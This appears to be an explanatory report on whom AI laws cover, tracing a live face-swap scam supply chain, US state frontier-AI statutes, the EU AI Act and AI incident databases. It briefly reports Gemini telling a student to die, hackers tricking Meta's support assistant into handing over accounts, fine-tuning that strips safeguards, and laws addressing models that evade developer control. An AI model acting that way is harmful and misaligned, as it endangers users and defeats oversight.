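# When AI laws target the wrong actors

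## What does it mean for an AI law to target the wrong actors?

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) must specify who has to obey it. It may place duties on companies that train the most capable models, businesses that use those models, or anyone who publishes a faked video. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) calls this choice the law's personal scope, as distinct from what the law regulates and where and when it applies. The people and organisations within that scope are the law's covered actors.

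US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). A common complaint about such laws is that they target the wrong actors by imposing duties on people who aren't doing the damage. This complaint can mean several things, which are easier to tell apart with an example.

### One scam, from the chip to the victim

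Haotian AI is a program that swaps the user's face for someone else's during a live video call. Its makers sell it on the messaging app Telegram. Burgess, Newman and Yang found in *The ultra-realistic AI face swapping platform driving romance scams* that they were marketing it to "pig butchering" scammers, who court a victim at length before taking the money. For 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter bought a copy and then had a Microsoft Teams call with a stranger who wore the reporter's face. Chongluadao's *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), a translation of the 404 Media investigation on a Vietnamese anti-fraud site, gives the price as $1,998 a year plus $498 for each custom face. The cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis traced more than $4 million into Haotian's wallets since October 2023. Huxiu's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), a Chinese-language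 account, puts the number of buyers at nearly 2,000. Dividing $4 million by the annual price gives roughly the same number, so Huxiu's figure may be an estimate rather than a count.

The chain begins with hardware. Haotian's staff would not sell until the buyer proved he had a powerful enough computer, above all one with an Nvidia 4080 Super, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Nvidia, the chip designer, sells the same card to gamers and fraudsters and does not see what either runs on it.

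The model developer is the party that trains a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over many examples until its outputs are good. Tom Cross, of the security firm GetReal Security, examined Haotian's files and found inswapper, a face-swapping model made by InsightFace, among other common AI libraries. InsightFace publishes a version of inswapper for research and forbids its commercial use. The company told 404 Media that it cannot control what anonymous people do with research code after publication.

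Haotian is the app maker. It wrapped freely available parts in an interface and added technical support, which Chongluadao describes as the product's real value. A technician takes over the buyer's computer remotely, switches off the firewall and has everything running within minutes. Haotian also builds faces to order from three to eight photographs. If that work involves retraining inswapper, Haotian is also a downstream modifier, someone who changes a model that another party built. It is unclear from Cross's findings whether it does. Erin West, a former prosecutor, told 404 Media that anyone bringing a case against such a seller would have to prove that it knew its customers were running scams or deliberately avoided finding out.

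The platforms involved are Telegram, where Haotian is sold, and WhatsApp, Zoom and Teams, where it is used in calls and its output appears to come from an ordinary webcam. Zoom told 404 Media that it would add a deepfake detector in the summer of 2026, but it is hard to know how much that will help. In a June 2025 study, a detector called Xception was right about 89% of the time on control samples but classified nearly every Haotian sample as genuine.

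A deployer is an organisation or person that puts an AI system to use, though laws and incident databases define the term differently. In the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, the deployer is presumably the gang that buys the software, and the user is the person in front of the camera. The user may not be a willing criminal, since traffickers hold some of the workers captive and force them to work.

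The victims are at the end of the chain. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a man who met a fake prime minister of Singapore on a Zoom call and lost US$3.8 million. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a US case in which the accused allegedly posed as chief executives, and then as outside lawyers, to get accounts staff to wire money abroad. The fraudsters in these two cases may well have used other software, but their victims are in the same position.

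Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI supply chain into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. One company can operate at several stages, as Google does. A stage can also be empty. The Haotian chain needs no cloud provider because the software runs on the buyer's own machine, so requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would reveal nothing. The face swap doesn't depend on a frontier developer either, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Other parts of the same trade do use frontier models. Huxiu describes a chat tool that connects to GPT models and lets one scammer keep up conversations with a hundred or more people at once, and adds that OpenAI found a Cambodian scam network using ChatGPT to produce fake passports and legal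 notices. The companies "involved in AI scams" therefore differ from one part of the scam to another.

### Weights, fine-tuning and compute

Many AI laws depend on a few technical terms. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model or change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so it can let customers use the model over the internet, watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer has no such control over the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. It estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months.

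Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its contracts, while someone else might fine-tune the same model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Researchers are working on ways to make models resist this, but the same report cites experiments in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid the protection. The precautions of the company that released an open-weight model may therefore have little effect on how the model behaves in use.

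Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of word-fragments in the training text. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would therefore take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The graphics card in the Haotian case would need thousands of years to do that much arithmetic.

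A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies. It is practical because compute is easy to measure, and training at this scale takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that outsiders can detect, some of them from satellite images. But lawmakers presumably care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules based on compute will miss their target if better algorithms let developers build dangerous abilities with little compute, or if models well short of the state of the art can already do serious harm. For example, a face-swapping model that runs live on a gaming PC is far below any threshold meant for frontier models.

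### Under-inclusive and over-inclusive laws

In Schuett's account, a legal definition is over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulation according to the regulation's own objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should have included. He applies this test to definitions of AI. A definition that covers every system able to achieve goals in the world fails in both ways. It includes programs that play games, which need no regulation, and leaves out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because such a car does not achieve its goals.

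The same test applies to the actors a law covers. A law is under-inclusive if it misses actors that matter to its purpose, and over-inclusive if it burdens actors that do not. A law meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon does not become under-inclusive by leaving out fraudsters who use face-swapping. Another law may also already cover the actors it misses. Fraud was a crime long before deepfakes, and prosecutors could bring the US charges that Woollacott describes without an AI law.

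There are at least two ways to measure the fit, and they can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical country, AI causes $100 million of harm in a year. One proposed law would cover the five largest developers, and a rival proposal would cover the 1,000 businesses that use AI in their work.

| | Law covering 5 developers | Law covering 1,000 businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that covered actors caused | $8 million of $100 million (8%) | $70 million of $100 million (70%) |
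| Covered actors that caused any harm | 4 of 5 (80%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

Fraudsters, whom neither law covers, caused the remaining $22 million. A critic of the developer law can truthfully say that 92% of the harm lies outside it. The law's sponsor can truthfully reply that four in five of the companies it covers have caused harm, whereas the rival law would put 970 blameless businesses through the same paperwork as 30 careless ones. Passing both laws would cover 78% of the harm, but only about 3% of the businesses covered would have caused any.

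Neither share is enough to judge whether a law is good. If the developer law exists to prevent a rare disaster that only those five companies could cause, last year's $100 million is little help in judging it. Some of the 970 businesses may have caused no harm because the prospect of a penalty made them careful. The example also assumes that only one party is responsible for each dollar of harm. In the Haotian case, somebody would have to decide whether to attribute a victim's loss to the gang, Haotian, InsightFace or some mixture of them, and the first share would depend on that decision.

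### Three different mistakes

Suppose a legislature passes a law to reduce deepfake fraud, but Haotian's business carries on as before. There are at least three explanations, and each calls for a different fix.

Lawmakers may have misjudged who causes the harm. If they believed that live face-swapping required the largest models, they would have put duties on frontier developers and missed a trade that runs on a research model and a gaming graphics card. Records of past incidents can expose this kind of error, at least for harms that have already happened. Lawmakers can correct it by covering a different class of actor.

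Lawmakers may also choose the right class of actors but get the trigger wrong, meaning the test that decides who falls into that class. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, gives the example of a failed Californian bill that treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model as a developer. A company can tell from its accounts whether it meets this test, but spending is a poor guide to danger. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards on a small budget stays outside the law, while a company that spends $11 million on teaching a model medical vocabulary falls under it. Lawmakers were right to think that modifiers matter, and evidence about who causes harm would only confirm that view, so it is the test that needs to change. Hacker and his co-authors would instead ask whether the fine-tuning significantly changed the model's risks, and they accept that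 everyone who fine-tunes a model would then have to check.

A law can also name the right people and have a well-made trigger, yet fail because the state cannot enforce it against them. Hacker and colleagues distinguish making a rule for companies abroad, which international law often allows, from enforcing it, which usually requires some power over the offender's staff or assets. Small states tend to lack that power over large foreign developers, though they do have it over the local businesses that deploy the models. Enforcement is even harder against Haotian. Chongluadao's founder says the company is in Cambodia, its staff deal with customers through Telegram accounts, and it takes payment in cryptocurrency. When WIRED asked Telegram about Haotian in December 2025, the official Haotian channel vanished, but the company kept selling.

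Still, the law's reach is a matter of degree. According to Chongluadao, a US investigation of scam compounds led to charges against two people from China and the seizure of cryptocurrency worth $700 million. The authorities also closed a Telegram channel that recruited workers for a compound in Cambodia. These results required investigators and money they could seize, and redrafting the definition of a covered actor would have added nothing to them.

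A law may also reasonably cover a party that did not cause the harm if that party is well placed to prevent it. For example, Zoom did not commit the fraud in these cases, but it can check its calls for synthetic faces. Such parties are gatekeepers, meaning they can block a harm by withholding access or support. The question of when lawmakers should put duties on gatekeepers is separate from the question of who did the harm.

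## Why do so many AI laws aim at the largest developers?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. The main duties in all three fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and take in more than $500 million a year. Lawmakers were concerned with harms that are rarer and much larger than those caused by sellers like Haotian. The laws rest on an argument that *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out before any of the three existed.

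### The argument from scale

The paper has 24 contributors, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It is about foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. A foundation model counts as frontier AI if it could have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. The contributors thought that no 2023 model had such abilities yet, so their argument concerned future models.

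The argument for aiming at the largest developers is roughly that the largest training runs were the most likely to produce a dangerous ability first, although nobody could say which run would do so. Larger runs had reliably produced more capable models, though particular skills sometimes appeared abruptly. The size of a run is also easy to measure, and developers plan it in advance because of the expense, so a company can tell before training starts whether a rule will apply. Finally, few companies can pay for such runs. At the prices of the time, 10^26 FLOP would have cost around $100 million or more in computing alone, and a company with that much to spend could also afford to comply.

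Regulating developers can be easier than regulating everyone who uses their models. Anderljung and colleagues accept that far more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one. But general-purpose models can end up with users nobody foresaw, so rules for a few safety-critical industries would miss many of them, and criminals and hostile states are harder to regulate than domestic companies. Developers can also easily lose control of a model once they release it to others. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites.

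The argument for targeting the largest developers is that they are the few parties a government can find and deal with before the harm becomes possible. It doesn't depend on developers doing the harm themselves, so showing that fraudsters or careless businesses cause most of today's AI harm does not refute it. A critic would have to show that dangerous abilities don't appear first in the largest models, that compute is a bad way to find those models, or that building them is no longer limited to a few rich firms.

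Anderljung and colleagues anticipated some of this. They presented 10^26 FLOP as one option among several and expected any definition to cover more models than it should. They left out narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a system for designing toxic molecules, partly because it is easier to hold someone liable for deliberately building one. They also conceded that if millions of people could one day build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate uses and prepare defences.

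The first step of the argument, that dangerous abilities appear first at the leading companies, has held up fairly well, at least for hacking. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that risks that were hypothetical when California passed its law in 2025 have since become documented concerns. The evidence is weaker on how long these abilities stay at the leading companies, and the best open-weight models are less than a year behind.

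### SB 1047 and its veto

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the first US rule to use the 10^26 FLOP figure. No model on the market had exceeded it then, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the number had appeared in state bills.

The first important bill of this kind was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. By the 2023 estimate, a run of that size cost about $100 million, so the two tests covered nearly the same models. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost about $50 million and fall outside the bill. The cost test would therefore have exempted smaller companies as they caught up with earlier frontier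 models.

The bill would have placed heavy duties on developers, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarises in its analysis of the bill that came next. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, a way to shut the whole system down and an outside auditor, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have paid up to 10% of the cost of its training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence, which is $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The bill also contained the $10 million test for fine-tuning that Hacker and his co-authors criticised.

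Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based only on their size, although "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

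In Schuett's terms, the first complaint is that the bill was under-inclusive, and the second is that it was over-inclusive. The first complaint is a forecast, and the veto message gives no example of such a small model. Anderljung and colleagues had already raised a similar concern because they expected better algorithms to make models below a fixed threshold more capable every year.

The second complaint is weaker as an objection to this particular bill. The same model may summarise emails in one office and be asked for help with a pathogen elsewhere, and its developer cannot know in advance which requests will come. Newsom's point better supports a different law about different harms, but that law would have its own drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2025), another Washington think tank, describes model-based and use-based regulation as the two familiar camps and notes that rules on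 use are often much more onerous. Such rules apply to everyone who uses the technology, as with the 1,000 businesses in the earlier example.

### What the working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any bill. On scope, the group advised lawmakers to start with marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. It doubted that any single threshold would suit every purpose, and it wanted a way to replace the metric as well as adjust the number. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an earlier version, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had praised the idea of fitting thresholds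 to a policy's purpose. They pointed out that a policy on algorithmic discrimination concerns different systems and actors from a policy on catastrophe.

The group also argued for aiming at large developers because frontier companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do, a reason that played a smaller part in the 2023 paper. It compared them with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. On this view, a law should cover the largest developers whether or not they turn out to be the source of the danger. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53, the law that followed, in much the same way. They say that acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so the law's first purpose is to produce information for later laws.

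### SB 53 and how it shrank

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. It sorts companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Companies in the lower tier have far fewer duties: they must report serious incidents, must not punish certain whistleblowers, and must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A hypothetical start-up that has raised $2 billion, earns $20 million a year and spends $150 million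 on a training run of 10^26 FLOP would not have to publish a safety plan, even though its model might be as dangerous as any on the market. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that only rents a model has no duties under the law.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

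- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first of the three involves a malicious person whom the model helps, while the other two involve harm done by the model itself. An attack on a power grid in which a gang directs a model step by step might therefore fall outside the definition, even if it caused $2 billion in damage, depending on how a court interpreted "meaningful" oversight. The list includes theft by false pretences, so fraud is covered in principle, but the $129 million deepfake case described earlier would not qualify, both because people ran it and because the loss was about an eighth of the minimum.

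SB 53 was broader for most of its time in the legislature. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. By September, according to the committee's later analysis, legislators had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They had also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. In addition, they had dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

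It is a little odd that Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, since both have the same compute threshold and are open to the same complaint about small models. The main change was in the duties, which offers a reasonable defence of his decision. SB 53 mainly makes companies write down what they do and publish it, so covering a harmless model creates some needless paperwork, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped a release. But lighter duties do nothing about the opposite error, since SB 53 excludes dangerous models below the threshold just as SB 1047 did.

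Politics also explains some of the pattern. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed and that those that became law match existing industry practice. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Each increase in the revenue threshold exempted some companies that might have objected. The scope of SB 53 therefore depends partly on which companies legislators could cover without losing the vote, as well as on a theory about where danger comes from.

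### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a different scope. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and aligned the act with California's law, according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*. The original version set a minimum compute cost of $100 million for the largest models. It also covered distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a larger one. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the minimum for smaller models at $5 million. The amendment replaced these provisions with a definition that companies already knew, which removed the only clause that covered capable models below the threshold.

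Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its scope is very similar, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes one prominent difference, which is that large developers must hire independent auditors. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits and published safety plans follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm also calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. A bipartisan draft bill in the US House uses the same definition.

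The fullest comparison of the three laws is *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute. He finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His judgement concerns what the laws require and leaves open whether they apply to the right companies.

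The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold ten times lower. It sets some rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it has no revenue test. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of its training data, its test results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The US state laws include no similar power.

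Two recent efforts rely on neither a threshold nor, so far, a statute. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord applies only to companies that agree to it.

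Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier companies, evaluators who work inside them, and letting the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anderljung and colleagues had warned of that danger in 2023, since regulators who depend on companies for expertise may end up with rules that suit those companies. The charge is harder to judge because the duties he proposed would apply to Anthropic too, rather than mainly to its smaller rivals.

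| Law or proposal | Covered actor | Trigger | Harm assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers, computing providers, auditors | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training cost | "Critical harm" that a model causes or enables |
| SB 53, California | Developers | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
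| RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | Developers | As in California | Mass casualties or billion-dollar damage |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Developers | As in California | Mass casualties or billion-dollar damage |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Developers of general-purpose models | Presumption at 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation |
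| White House accord (2026) | Six named companies | Voluntary agreement | Weak controls inside the companies |
| Amodei's proposals (2026) | Frontier companies | Being at the frontier; a much stronger model for the waiting period | Dangerous models, and AI progress too fast to manage |

Every row covers only developers, except the accord and part of SB 1047. Howell (2026), also writing for AEI, objects in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that the risks in industries that use AI matter just as much, and that frontier developers can't and shouldn't be expected to manage them alone. This objection applies to a government that has only frontier laws. California and Illinois also have rules on automated decisions and discrimination, which apply to how people use a system.

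### Does training compute still track ability?

All the statutes in the table use training compute as a stand-in for danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the connection between the two is weakening. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from huge amounts of it. For years, more pretraining was the main route to a better model, which helped governments because they could find the few companies that mattered by tracking chips. By early 2025, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, possibly because good training text was running short, but models kept improving by other means.

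One of those means is reasoning at the time of use. A model can work through a problem at length before it answers, trying several approaches and checking them. Each answer takes more computing, but the training total does not change, so the same model can become more able without getting closer to a legal threshold. Another means is distillation, which gives a small model much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT.

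Ordinary gains in efficiency also add up. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2026 and no longer meet California's definition. By 2029 it would take about 6 × 10^24 and fall below the EU's threshold too, though it would be just as dangerous.

The state laws are less exposed to this objection than they may seem. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) points out that SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) along with pretraining. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Caputo is less sure about the EU, where the law refers to the cumulative compute used for training and regulators may have to interpret that phrase broadly. The leading companies also still train at scale. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was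 the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Compute therefore remains a decent way to identify the leading companies, though it is a poor way to tell whether a model just below the threshold is safe, which was Newsom's complaint.

### Who can change the definition

No single figure can fix both problems with a fixed compute threshold, because they require opposite changes. A legislature that wants to cover only a handful of models has to raise the threshold if more than 200 will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but it has to lower the threshold if efficient methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

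California's revenue test partly solves the first problem, since most of those 200 models could come from companies too small for the main duties, but it makes the second slightly worse. The EU sets a low threshold, lets companies argue that a model above it shouldn't be covered, and lets officials designate smaller models. This addresses both problems, but it creates more work for officials and gives companies less certainty.

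Measures other than compute also have problems. A Michigan bill covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Spending doesn't depend on the training method, but it predicts danger no better than compute does. The Center for Data Innovation wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and update a definition based on capabilities, which are closer to what lawmakers care about. But as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023, someone must then assess a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and developers want to know before they start training.

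The EU partly avoids this by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. But this also means that older models drop out of the category as newer ones overtake them. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen can still do so after a better one appears, though that ability may matter less if society's defences have improved by then.

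The laws also differ in who may change their scope. SB 1047 would have created a board that could update its scope. Anderljung and colleagues had floated a threshold that falls automatically, by formula, as methods improve, much as other laws adjust sums of money for inflation. In the EU, the Commission can amend the thresholds without a new act of parliament. SB 53 has the slowest process, because only the legislature can adopt changes. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend different criteria, including ones based on what models can do. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

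## Who causes the harm in recorded AI incidents?

Frontier laws mainly address disasters that have not happened, while their critics tend to point to harm that has already occurred, such as wrongful arrests, car crashes and faked nude photographs of schoolgirls. Volunteers and researchers have gathered thousands of these cases in public databases of AI incidents, which are events where an AI system contributed to harm or, in some databases, to a near miss. If one kind of actor appeared repeatedly in the records, lawmakers would have a reason to cover it. Some patterns do appear, but several depend on who wrote the records and how they filled in a few fields.

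### How the databases collect incidents

Most of the evidence comes from three databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project, opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025 (Hoffmann 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*). Anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. The editors accept alleged harms and require only a plausible argument that harm occurred (Richards, Benn and Zilka 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). Most submitters send in a single report, but a handful have sent hundreds, and the most prolific are current or former editors.

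The second database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, also relies on public submissions and manual review. It covers disputes as well as injuries. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) studies 202 privacy and ethics cases from the repository, including South Korea's plan for AI-powered textbooks. The government delayed the plan after more than 56,000 parents objected, though it is debatable whether anyone had been harmed.

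The third is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Software compiles it by grouping news stories about the same event, and it covers both incidents and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left the monitor out because it is curated automatically and uses a broader definition.

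Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined records from the AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD monitor in *Whose Risks Count?*. They removed hazards and stories that didn't involve AI and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 of these, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. The merged set therefore mostly reflects what news-gathering software picks up, whereas a study of the AIID alone reflects what a small group of editors noticed. The total may be slightly too high because the researchers kept records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same event.

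### Who counts as a deployer

The AIID defines a developer as whoever produced all or part of the AI system, and a deployer as whoever is responsible for the system once it is in use. Allmendinger and colleagues instead use the EU AI Act's definitions. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

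Researchers can classify the actors in the same event differently depending on which of these definitions they use. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a graduate student to die after he had asked for help with coursework on ageing adults. Allmendinger and colleagues record Google's parent company, Alphabet, as the provider and list no deployer, because the student was using the chatbot privately. Hoffmann treats a company that runs its own chatbot as both developer and deployer, and the person typing as a user, which would make Google the deployer of Gemini as well.

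Hackers are harder to classify. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to hand over other people's Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. The AIID lists these hackers as deployers alongside Meta, so counting the names in the deployer field would put them in the same group as hospitals and police forces. Allmendinger and colleagues went back to the news articles and recorded only Meta as the deployer. Richards and colleagues counted a deployer entered as "unknown-hacker" as unknown.

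The makers of face-swapping scams are no easier to classify. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' rules, a gang that runs a scam for money is a deployer, so the gang that buys Haotian's software would be one. A pupil who fakes a nude picture of a classmate is a private user. InsightFace, whose research model the software contains, would be an "upstream provider", a category their main analysis leaves out. Under the AIID's definition, InsightFace would be a developer because it produced part of the system.

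Even with fixed rules, it is harder to identify who used a system (the deployer) than who made it (the provider). Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models independently label a sample of the same incidents in three runs. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.86 to 0.92 on providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 on deployers.

### Six routes to harm

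Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked how each harm came about. She first looked for recurring patterns in more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied closely. Those incidents were not randomly selected, so she then tested the resulting categories on 200 drawn at random from the AIID.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
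|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a tool to do harm | Apps that make a clothed person in a photo appear naked |
| Misuse | A user turns someone else's tool to harm | Users of the forum 4chan made celebrities' cloned voices say hateful things |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone hacks or tricks the system | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or treats groups unfairly | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of recipients |
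| Failure of human oversight | People accept the system's mistakes | Britain cancelled visas after software flagged 97% of English-test recordings as suspicious |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in its setting | Starbucks's scheduling software gave staff erratic hours |

Hoffmann classes the first three mechanisms as intentional and the others as unintentional, and she concludes that most incidents were unintentional. AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89 of the 200 incidents. The counts add up to more than 200 because an incident could fall under more than one mechanism.

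In another 48 incidents, almost a quarter of the sample, somebody clearly meant harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether the tool's maker did or only its user. A fake nude might come from an app made for that purpose or from a general image generator that a user tricked, and outsiders can rarely see which model produced a picture. This gap is serious for lawmakers because a ban on building such apps would reach the purpose-built ones but do little about the misuse of general generators.

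Accidents can be just as hard to attribute to one party. In Arkansas, a vendor supplied the algorithm and a state agency used it to decide how much care disabled people received. Neither found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. In the visa case, a testing company ran the voice-recognition software, two of its employees had to confirm each invalid result, and the British government acted on the list. A database entry can list all of these parties, but not how much of the harm each one caused.

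Developers' apparent share of the harm depends on whether a study counts causes or responsible parties. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* examines 202 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and traces 58% to organisational causes, 34% to human ones, 12% to technical faults and 5% to developers, with some incidents counted more than once. Yet it also finds that developers and their partners are the largest group of responsible parties. Both results can hold because "developer causes" covers only systems built with objectionable functions. When a developer trains a model on people's data without asking them, the cause counts as organisational, though the developer is still responsible. The sample also favours such cases because the researchers selected incidents labelled in the repository as privacy or ethics issues.

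### Does harm follow capability?

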